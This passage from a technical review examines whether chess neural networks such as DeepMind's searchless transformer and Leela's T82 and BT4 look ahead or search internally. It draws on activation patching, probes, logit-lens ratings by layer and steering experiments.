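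These numbers show that the network is not a lookup table of positions. Such a table would have contained the starting positions of only about 133 puzzles, but the largest transformer solved about 9,540. The network is not a lookup table for openings either, because the team removed duplicate positions from the training data, so even the most popular openings appeared only a handful of times. In a separate comparison, small networks solved 83.3% of the puzzles when trained on data without duplicates, and 49.9% when common positions appeared as often as in real games.

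Ruoss and colleagues take this as a sign that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. That is right about the outputs, but it leaves open how the network computes them. Recognising familiar arrangements and searching internally could both produce good scores for new positions.

A test on Fischer random chess suggests that familiar arrangements matter. In this variant the pieces move as usual, but those on the back rank start in a shuffled order. The smallest transformer had a blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but reached only 1539 in the variant against bots. A network that looks ahead should be able to follow lines of play from any starting arrangement, but its evaluation at the end of each line could still suffer, so the drop is only weak evidence against look-ahead. The team did not test the larger networks on the variant.

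### Depth at a fixed number of parameters

A transformer can carry out steps that depend on one another only in successive layers, so a deeper network might have room to unroll more of a search. Ruoss and colleagues asked whether deeper networks play better, keeping the number of parameters fixed by making the deeper networks narrower. They trained these small networks on one million games and tested them on 1,000 puzzles.

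| Layers | Puzzles solved | Positions where it picks Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They conclude that depth is important, but only up to about 16 layers.

The gain between four and eight layers is large, but it isn't evidence of search in particular, since a network that recognises patterns can also build more complex patterns with more layers. Neither search nor pattern recognition obviously explains the drop from two layers to four. The drop appears in both columns, so an unlucky set of puzzles cannot be the cause, but a bad training run could be. The table gives one result per depth and doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

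The differences in puzzle scores among the three deepest networks are within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 puzzles. The other column is more precise because it is based on about 62,000 positions, and there the 16-layer network scores slightly higher than the 8-layer and 32-layer networks.

The plateau does not show that extra sequential steps were useless, because the deeper networks were also narrower. The parameter count of a transformer grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of its width, so going from 8 layers to 32 with the same number of parameters means roughly halving the width. A 32-layer network has four times as many steps but about half as much room for intermediate results at each step, and the loss of room could cancel out any benefit from the added steps. The two largest networks in the main experiment have the same width,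 with 8 and 16 layers. The deeper one is 40 Elo points stronger and fails on 4.6% of puzzles instead of 5.5%, but it also has twice as many parameters, so that comparison does not isolate depth either.

### The dispute over the word "grandmaster"

The claim of grandmaster-level play rests on a Lichess rating of 2895 from 174 games against human challengers. To become a grandmaster, a player needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, which uses a different scale. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a post on an online forum, estimated that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for the same skill, and perhaps more at the top. Lichess also does not match people with bots automatically, so the opponents had sought out a strong bot to play. The post's author was also puzzled that the team had asked chess masters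 to comment on the games but not to play against the network.

Members of the team replied under the post that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost 2 of 365 games against opponents from beginners to grandmasters. They said such results were hard to publish, partly for legal reasons and partly because strong players do not like to lose in public. The post's author accepted this and added a correction at the top. Another commenter, who often plays on Lichess, wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of about 2600 to 2800 there.

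The 6–0 result is the best evidence in the exchange. Two evenly matched players would rarely produce that score, although it came against one opponent and the team gave no further details. The record of 2 losses in 365 games is harder to interpret without knowing how many of the opponents were beginners. Together with the rating, these results make it fairly likely that the network plays blitz at grandmaster level.

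Blitz is also the format that suits the network best. Grandmasters earn their title mainly in games that last for hours, and one commenter asked for games of that length against strong players, because a player without tree search does not improve with more time. The network would use its 57 milliseconds however long the game, while a human with an hour can check many more lines. Its rating against humans should therefore fall as games get longer, though nobody has measured by how much. The fall would come from its inability to use extra time, so it would not show whether its layers follow lines of play.

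In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues wrote that no network of this kind had been tested at classical time controls, so they avoid the word "grandmaster". The only record against humans that they found outside Lichess blitz is a five-game exhibition in which Leela's BT4 network beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0, as reported by Lin and colleagues. Newer ratings still come from games between programs. *CHSM8* (2026), an October paper about a chess transformer that follows written instructions about style, rates DeepMind's smallest network at 2403 from games against Stockfish. The same network had a rating of 2025 in the original tournament, which had a different pool of players.

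A separate objection was that the Leela project already had networks at least as strong. The first version of the DeepMind paper did not compare against them. On February 21, 2024, Leela Chess Zero published a comparison on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. Its BT4 network, which chose each move in one pass, solved more of them than the 270-million-parameter transformer, which scored every legal move. Monroe and Chalmers then played 1,000 games between that transformer and a single-pass player that used a 243-million-parameter Leela-style network. The single-pass player came out 48 points ahead. Ruoss and colleagues added Leela's networks to the later version of their paper and acknowledged that they are stronger than the transformer when neither uses search.

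Monroe and colleagues estimate that the DeepMind transformer needs 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, against 7.6 billion for Leela-CF's policy, which is rated higher. The estimate assumes only 20 legal moves per position, so the true ratio is probably well above the 56 to 1 these figures give. Ruoss and colleagues point out that Leela explicitly aims for strong play with little computation and that its design includes features specific to chess. They wanted to find out how well a standard transformer could play by imitating a search, and the comparison with Leela does not affect that result.

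### Chess models with extra steps

Several newer models use a fixed procedure to apply a network repeatedly, so researchers can test whether extra steps help. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 5 million ChessBench positions to turn each position into a list of numbers, so that positions with similar Stockfish evaluations get similar lists. The average list for positions won by White minus the average for positions won by Black gives a direction of advantage, and a new position scores higher the more closely its list points in that direction. To choose a move, a program scores the position after every legal move, keeps the three best, scores their continuations, and repeats this to a fixed depth.

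This is an explicit search that gains a lot from depth, although Hamara and colleagues present it as planning inside the learned space of positions, without deep search. The larger of their two networks has an estimated rating of 2115 when it looks two half-moves ahead, then 2318, 2433 and 2538 at depths three to five, and 2593 at depth six. The last step adds 55 points, about half as much as the one before. They attribute the smaller gain to the rule of keeping only three positions, which discards some strong lines early. In a follow-up, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) varied both the depth and the number of moves kept for two networks. Depth again brought the largest gains. With their basic scoring rule, keeping three moves was clearly better than keeping one or two, but keeping five added little.

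The model of Ye and colleagues takes the current position and a block of blank tokens for its next move, the position after it, the opponent's reply, and so on for four moves. It fills in the blanks over 20 passes, and after each pass it resets the tokens with the lowest confidence, fewer each time. This method, called discrete diffusion, generates a whole sequence by gradually removing noise from it. Ye and colleagues train the model on the lines that Stockfish would play and call the result implicit search. But the model develops one line and does not compare it with others, so in the terms used here it can look ahead but does not search.

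Training the model to write out future moves and positions improved its play. With 100,000 training games, the diffusion model reached a rating of 1995 in Ye and colleagues' tournament and solved 58% of puzzles, while a transformer of the same size that outputs a move directly reached 1467 and solved 21%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning how moves change the board. When Ye and colleagues replaced Stockfish's future moves in the training data with random ones, but kept the resulting positions correct, the model still picked Stockfish's best move in 39.5% of test positions. It did so in 41.3% when trained with Stockfish's future moves, and in 22.1% when trained without future moves or positions.

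Running more diffusion passes at inference improved the model's choice of move, but Ye and colleagues call the improvement modest compared with that from adding layers. They also trained one model on futures of different lengths and then varied how far ahead it had to write. It chose Stockfish's best move most often, in 38.1% of positions, when it wrote one step beyond its own move. The figure fell to 37.0% at three steps, the longest future it had seen in training, and to 32.7% at seven. Separate models trained for each length did not show this decline, so it probably came from how the single model was trained rather than from looking further ahead.

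Adding layers, by contrast, kept improving performance. The table gives the share of positions in which each type of network, trained on the same 100,000 games, chose Stockfish's best move.

| Layers | Transformer that outputs a move | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.4% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 36.9% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 36.6% | 48.7% |
| 16 | 35.0% | 51.9% |

The transformer stops improving at four layers, while the diffusion model is still improving at 16. Both use the same basic architecture, so where extra layers stop helping depends partly on what the network has to learn. The plateau that Ruoss and colleagues found at 16 layers may therefore reflect their training setup more than a limit on how much depth helps in chess.

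Ye and colleagues also put a conventional Monte Carlo tree search around their transformers. With 100 simulations per move, the combined player reached a rating of 1469, two points more than the transformer without search. When they varied the number of simulations, its accuracy stopped rising after about 50, which they attribute to value network errors that build up as the tree grows. This system explicitly searches, yet its returns to extra computation are flat. Other explicit searches do gain. In results included in *CHSM8*, ChessLFM's own search adds about 310 rating points and takes 30 times as long per move.

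## Look-ahead found inside a Leela network

Jenner and colleagues examined the activations of T82, the Leela network from the 2024 tournament, to find out how a network chooses a move in one pass. T82 must be a transformer, because their experiments edit attention weights, which a convolutional network doesn't have. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, but they had no published description of it.

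T82's architecture makes it fairly easy to study. The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square, and it scores a move using only the final lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve. If so, the list for h4 in the knight-sacrifice puzzle should contain information about the rook's mating move while the network is still choosing White's current move.

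### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The papers on this network count each player's turn as one move. In the knight sacrifice, knight to g6 is the first move, Black's capture is the second and rook to h4 is the third.

Jenner and colleagues did not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position, so they selected positions where looking ahead would be most useful. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both players. To remove the easy ones, they discarded any puzzle in which Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They also required T82 to give at least 50% to each of the solver's moves, because if T82 fails a puzzle, it is unclear which line to look for inside the network. Finally, they required Little Demon 2 to give at least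 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was one particular third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed. Sacrifices are heavily overrepresented among them. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

### Activation patching on the knight sacrifice

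*Activation patching* measures whether a network uses the information at a particular place inside it. The method uses a clean position and a corrupted version that differs in a small but decisive detail. The researchers run the network on both and record the activations. Then they run it on the clean position again, but at one layer they replace one square's activations with those from the corrupted run and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the correct move loses probability, the replaced activations contained information that differs between the two positions and affects the network's choice.

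In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the corrupted position differs from the original on h6. A piece on that square blocks the rook's check from h4 to Black's king on h8, so White has given up a knight for nothing. A player who calculates the whole line would notice the difference immediately, but one judging by the position's general look might not.

Jenner and colleagues generated such positions automatically. For each puzzle they tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. Among those that pushed T82's probability for the correct move below 10% but hardly lowered the small network's, they chose the one that changed the small network's output least. T82 normally also receives the preceding positions of the game, which an altered board lacks, so they trained T82 a little further until it played equally well without them.

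Patching the clean run one square at a time has the largest effect on h6 in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers the effect is largest on g6, because the network reads the knight move's score from that square. In the middle layers it is largest on h4, where the rook will give mate.

The same sequence appears on average across all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in *log odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, with layers numbered from 0 to 14, patching the third move's landing square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding only the corrupted square and the first move's landing square. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a probability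 of 50% to 37%. The third move's square had more than three times this effect, even though picking the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle favors the other squares.

Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles.

### One attention entry out of 1.5 million

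The rook move can influence the choice of the knight move only if information travels from h4 to g6. In a transformer, squares exchange information through *attention heads*. T82 has 24 in each layer, or 360 in all. Each head computes a 64 by 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square takes from every other square.

Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. In the example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6.

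They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, so an effect of this size is hard to explain unless information about the later move matters for the current one. In most puzzles, though, the log odds fell by less than 1.5. L12H12 is probably one of several routes for this information, and some puzzles may not depend on look-ahead at all.

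Other heads seem to work out what the third move leads to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. If the third move brings a knight to a new square and the network considers what it could attack from there, the knight heads should carry information out of that square, even though no knight stands on it yet. The researchers tested this on puzzles that continue beyond the third move. In the heads for the piece that makes that move, they blocked the flow of information out of its new square, sparing only the connection to the square the piece comes from. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

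This result comes closest to showing that T82 follows a line of play. The patching and L12H12 results show that the third move's square matters, while this one suggests that the network works out what a piece would do after arriving there.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to name the third move. It gives each square $y$ a probability of being the third move's landing square,

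$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left( h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c \right)$$

where $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the network's list of numbers for square $y$ after a given layer, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are what the probe learns. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The form copies the way L12H12 computes its weights, so the probe tests whether $g6$ and $h4$ "match" in the sense that this head uses. A second probe of the same form finds the square that the piece comes from.

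The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rises through the network and peaks at 92% (±1) for the landing square after layer 12. The same probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of T82 reaches 15% (±2), so the probe alone cannot compute the move from the layout of the pieces.

In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. He said the interventions make the case for look-ahead more robust but still require some interpretation. His team had also tried removing the probe's direction from the activations, which often damaged the network's play, but so did random changes. They had no experiment in which adding a vector from the probe made T82 choose a particular other move.

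T82 therefore does not yet meet the second condition that Taufeeque and colleagues set for a causally represented plan. The evidence that its future moves matter comes from patching and cutting attention weights, and the probe adds evidence that information about those moves is present in a simple form.

### Limits of the first study

Jenner and colleagues followed only the line recorded as best in each puzzle, and they say they did not test whether T82 compares lines. In the interview, Jenner described two possible procedures. The network might register that a rook mate on h4 would be good and choose the move that prepares it. Or it might go through several current moves, find good follow-ups for each and use them to evaluate the moves. Only the second procedure would be search, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

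The selection of puzzles also limits the result. The 22,500 puzzles are hard, they mostly involve sacrifices, and T82 solves all of them. In the 17% where the first two moves land on different squares, nearly all the effects are weaker, and zeroing the single L12H12 entry has less effect than zeroing the head's other entries. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect. These results don't show how much of T82's playing strength comes from look-ahead in ordinary positions, where a good move often needs no calculation.

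Two later checks strengthen the finding. In the published version of their study, Jenner and colleagues report that the results also hold for T82's value output, which shares its layers with the policy. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the three tests on puzzles that T82 gets wrong and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects.

### How far ahead T82 looks

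*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Because the effects depend on which moves share a landing square, Cruz labelled each puzzle by its sequence of landing squares. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands on another, while a 123 puzzle has three different landing squares.

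| Pattern | Landing squares | Heads that matter most when patched |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Reply captures on the first move's square, third move goes elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | Third move lands on the square of the reply | No single head |
| 123 | Three different squares | No single head |

So the head that Jenner and colleagues found is mostly specialized for sacrifices, particularly those leading to mate. In some five-move puzzles without a mate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries the information back instead.

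Patching the fifth move's landing square also lowers the odds of the correct first move. The effect is strong for the pattern 11223, in which the first four moves form two pairs that each share a square. It is moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the reply before it. Patching the third move's landing square produces the same ordering, with the strongest effect in 112 puzzles and the weakest in 122 puzzles. Cruz concludes that T82 uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances.

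The seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of T82's look-ahead. On about 2,200 puzzles with exactly seven moves, patching that move's square has a small effect, and a probe predicts the move only slightly better than a probe trained on a randomly initialised network. Probes can also predict the opponent's replies, with high accuracy for the early ones, even though patching those squares has little direct effect. This suggests that T82 represents the replies but either uses them indirectly or stores them in a form that patching one square does not disturb.

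A network that looks ahead at most seven moves can still solve longer puzzles, because it runs again after each reply and needs only a good first move each time. It can often choose that move without calculating the line to its end.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. T82 might have stored many patterns that each span several moves. For the knight sacrifice, such a pattern could require a king on h8, a pawn that must leave h7 to capture on g6, and a rook that can reach the h-file. A probe could then read the rook move from the pattern, and disturbing h4 would break the pattern.

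The patching results fit this explanation well, but the results on piece heads and longer lines fit it less well, because they suggest that T82 reuses general components for different pieces and at different distances. The two accounts also differ less than they seem to, because a pattern that depends on whether the rook can reach h4 after the capture already uses the consequences of future moves, and so counts as look-ahead in the sense used here. The remaining dispute is over how well the ability would carry over to positions unlike those in training.

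### Two lines at once

Cruz also tested whether T82 considers more than one line. The test used puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. Each had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the solver's four moves all had to land on different squares. Cruz also excluded mates, which T82 seems to handle differently. Only some 600 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

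Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A, and the reverse also held. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move. The network's choice between two current moves can therefore depend on what would happen two turns later in the line it does not play. Cruz takes this as evidence that T82 considers alternative sequences.

The result shows look-ahead along two lines in the same pass, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues found. It does not show that the network's layers compare the lines. The policy gives each move a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities, so the log odds of A are

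$$z_A - \ln \sum_{m \neq A} e^{z_m}$$

Lowering B's score raises the odds of A, even if the computations behind the two scores never interact. Cruz's results for L12H12 are consistent with this. In these puzzles the head carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, with no significant flow between the lines.

The network follows two lines and scores each, and its final step favors the one with the higher score. This would be a minimal search if the scores reflected how good the outcomes are, but Cruz did not test that. The scores might instead reflect how strongly the position resembles others in which such a move was good. These puzzles don't help decide between the two explanations, because each has only one winning move and Cruz chose those in which T82 could hardly distinguish that move from an inferior one.

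Jenner described to Filan a small unpublished experiment that bears more directly on outcomes. The team set up a few puzzles in which two different first moves lead to checkmate. The network's evaluation of the position stayed high when they disrupted one of the mates and fell when they disrupted both. A search would behave this way, because it values a position by its best line.

The policy's conversion of scores into probabilities cannot explain this result, since the evaluation is not a choice between moves. But a simpler explanation than search is that each mate may separately push the expected result close to a certain win, so removing one leaves the evaluation near its ceiling. Jenner said the team had only tried this briefly and had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

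Cruz looked for puzzles with two different mates in two that both start with a sacrifice, found none in the Lichess database, and built some by hand. In these positions, L12H12 carried information between the two lines. But T82 sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple cases.

### Tracing a move through BT4

Lin and colleagues studied BT4, the stronger Leela network, and tried to trace everything that contributes to a move. Because a single activation in a neural network usually mixes several meanings, they trained a substitute for each part of each layer that rewrites its computation using *features*, simpler units that are mostly inactive. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. For example, one feature is active on squares with an enemy knight, and another on squares where the player's own queen can give mate. To find the features behind a move,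 the researchers removed features one at a time and recorded how the move's probability changed. They then linked features that strongly affect each other and called the result a reasoning pathway.

Lin and colleagues applied this method to the same knight sacrifice. The pathway for knight to g6 contains both a representation of the h7 pawn guarding g6 and a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack. A feature in the last layer then carries information about the mate back to g6. They thus found the same route from h4 to g6 in a different network with a different method. In another position, BT4 moves a knight to stop a threatened mate on h7. Features in the last two layers mark that the knight could defend h7 and then pass this information back to the square where the knight lands.

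To see how BT4 handles rival moves, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two highest-ranked moves in a position. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by under 2% in positions where the top move led by at least 80 percentage points. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67% on average and those on the rival's pathway by about 2%. They describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

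The numbers are better evidence of parallel processing than of reasoning. The sets include every kind of influential feature, even simple piece detectors, and the researchers did not count how many represent future moves. BT4 could therefore score each move separately, using little look-ahead for most of them. The weak links between pathways also suggest that, as in T82, the moves compete mainly when the policy turns scores into probabilities.

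Their main case study is the position mentioned earlier, in which BT4 ranks a pawn capture above a queen capture on h7 that gives mate. The network has much of what it needs to find the mate. Attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 encode that White's bishop on d3 covers h7, and weakening them lowered the probability of the queen move from 28.8% to 0.7%. Another feature tracks which squares Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied it onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability fell to 9.3%.

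The mistake comes partly from White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raises the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Keeping the pawn but removing the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues think BT4 gives too much weight to defensive considerations connected with this pawn.

This is evidence that BT4 does not reliably compare the outcomes of moves, as a search would. Checkmate is worth a full win with or without a pawn on g2, so a procedure that valued each move by its result would choose the queen capture in both positions. BT4 seems instead to add up many considerations, and the result of the line is only one of them. A single position cannot show how common this is, and the substitutes are imperfect copies that in the worst layers miss well over a quarter of the variation in the original outputs.

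Neither later study demonstrates search. Cruz comes closest by showing that the later moves of two lines can affect one decision. Lin and colleagues confirm look-ahead but show that BT4 scores rival moves largely separately.

### Look-ahead without any use for extra time

Extra time does not change T82's move. Within its single pass, information about a move two turns away builds up on that move's landing square around layer 10 and reaches the square of the current move around layer 12. Disturbing this information changes the network's choice. Flat returns to extra time are therefore not evidence that a network fails to look ahead.

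Neither T82 nor BT4 yet provides a similar counterexample for search.

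## Winning moves that Leela finds and does not play

T82 always runs all 15 of its layers, but researchers can work out which move it would choose if it had to stop after the fifth or the tenth. Comparing these choices measures the returns to computation within a single pass. Sandmann and colleagues did this at every layer in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (August 2025), and in more detail in a November 2026 version. They found that playing strength hardly rises through the middle of the network, and that in thousands of puzzles the winning move is the network's top choice at some layer but not at the output.

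### Reading a move from each layer

The method is the *logit lens*, which the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* described for language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the lists of numbers it receives, so the lists in the middle of the network resemble the final ones. The network's output stage can often turn these middle lists into a prediction. After every layer, the lens gives a guess at the next word in a language model, or a probability for every legal move in T82.

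T82 needs an extra step because each of its layers rescales the lists twice, so a list taken from layer 8 has not gone through the rescalings of layers 9 to 14. Sandmann and colleagues put the list through the later rescalings, set to zero everything the later layers would add, and computed the policy output from the result. They also removed the constant offsets that the rescalings add. Keeping the offsets changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

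### Ratings by layer

Sandmann and colleagues entered the move choices from each layer in a tournament, with 400 games between every pair of players, and also ran them as bots on Lichess. They set the tournament's rating scale by giving Leela's policy-only player the 2292 rating it had in the 2024 tournament.

| Move read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz, against bots |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
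| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 2 | 730 | 655 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 906 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14 (whole network) | 2268 | 2099 |

Layers 6 to 11 add 124 points in total, or about 21 each. The last three layers add 239, 314 and 598. The Lichess ratings have a margin of ±45 points and come from a small pool of weak bots, but they follow the same pattern.

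The rating is nearly flat from layer 5 to layer 11, but this does not necessarily mean that these layers do little. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in layer 10. The rating then jumps at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12. Look-ahead may contribute to this jump, but it probably isn't the main source of the late gains, because the largest one comes from layer 14, after all the look-ahead heads that Cruz and Jenner and colleagues identified.

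### What the lens can miss

Because T82 scores a move from its starting and landing squares alone, the lens can miss information stored elsewhere. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, information about the rook mate on h4 cannot raise the lens's score for knight to g6 until a layer has copied it to one of the knight's two squares. A middle layer can therefore compute something the choice depends on without raising the move's score at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns of the equivalent problem in language models, where information that a model relies on in later layers may not appear among the top-ranked words.

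The other difficulty is that the output stage learned to read the lists from the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same features differently. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), and they found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some language models. They therefore train a small translation for each layer to bring its prediction as close as possible to the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues decided against this method because the training penalises disagreement between a layer and the output, which they wanted to study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the translation can obscure intermediate steps, because it mainly shows what the model is likely to predict.

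The ratings therefore depend on both how much the network has computed by a given layer and how well the output stage can read it. They don't measure how well a network with that many layers could play. DeepMind's eight-layer transformer, with 136 million parameters, is rated 2259 when it runs one pass for every legal move, while T82 read after its first eight layers would be rated about 1030. DeepMind trained its eight layers to produce a usable answer, but T82's training scored only the last layer's output.

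### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not at the output. In their main example, Black can force mate by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The table shows how the probabilities of this move and two queen retreats change.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
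|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

T82 plays the retreat to c8, after which Stockfish evaluates Black as almost five pawns behind. T82's own value output agrees with Stockfish after each move is played, giving Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

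The winning move's early lead is weak evidence that the network had found the mate. At layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability and only one of them wins, so the lens may be showing a general tendency to capture. The winning capture's rise to 88% at layer 12 is better evidence. When the researchers removed the one L12H12 weight that carries information about the third move, that capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

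To collect more cases, the team filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They discarded puzzles that a weaker network finds easy, which also removed captures that look attractive at first sight. But this time T82 had to miss the first move and find the rest of the winning line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of those they could test, disturbing the third move's landing square lowered the odds of the correct move more than nearly all disturbances of random squares did. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

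These checks show that information about the winning line is present, but not that it put the correct move in the lead. To test whether it did, the team took 2,068 puzzles with signs of look-ahead in which the correct move still led at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight made the move lose its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they removed the strongest other weight in the same head. Also removing the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control.

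Sandmann and colleagues conclude that T82 computes the correct solution but does not use it. Their results support this well for a large minority of the puzzles. The percentages are lower bounds, because look-ahead information can also travel by other routes. However, the correct move led at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, and in some of the others it may have led at an earlier layer for reasons unrelated to the winning line.

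### The shift toward safe moves

In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, T82 plays a quiet move instead. This suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the late layers favor safety, so they measured how safe each layer's moves are.

Their yardstick was Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 whose evaluation adds up hand-written terms such as king safety and threats against pieces. For a term $c$ and layer $\ell$, they computed

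$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s'_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the current position, $s'_m$ the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ the probability that the lens gives the move at that layer. The result is the average change in the term if a player drew moves from that layer's probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers moved toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

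To test whether this shift causes the errors, the team pushed the network the other way. They calculated the average direction in which a square's list of numbers must change to raise the whole network's preference for a given term. They then added a multiple of this direction to all 64 lists at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

Here $h$ is a square's list, $v$ is the direction, $\bar{n}$ is the average size of the lists at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. This technique is called *activation steering*. The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats.

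On 10,000 general puzzles, steering raised T82's solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With steering, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Random directions tuned the same way helped far less. The researchers chose the setting on these general puzzles, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles outside that set and recovered 71.7% of them.

Pushing the network toward aggression should help on puzzles even when it has not found the solution, because most puzzles reward a forcing move. Steering did solve 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the correct move had never led at any layer, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. These figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles T82 failed were forgotten, so forgetting explains a sizeable minority of its failures.

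Sandmann and colleagues also considered whether steering just makes captures and checks more likely. Terms that closely track such moves tended to work better, but three of the four safety terms worked better than expected from this trend. Another result suggests that steering weakens a late override. Steering was nearly as effective at layer 2 as at layer 13, yet in the forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds arose in the final layer.

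These results don't show that the steered network is a better chess player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 on puzzle solutions, its puzzle score also rose, but it played worse in games. A tendency toward safe moves probably helps T82 in ordinary positions, where most sacrifices lose.

### What a search does with the same puzzles

T82 learned from the results of tree searches, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the searches themselves preferred the safe moves. They ran Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced T82's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed T82 toward the solution. The authors think T82 instead learned a preference that suits its training positions and carries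 over to puzzles where it is wrong.

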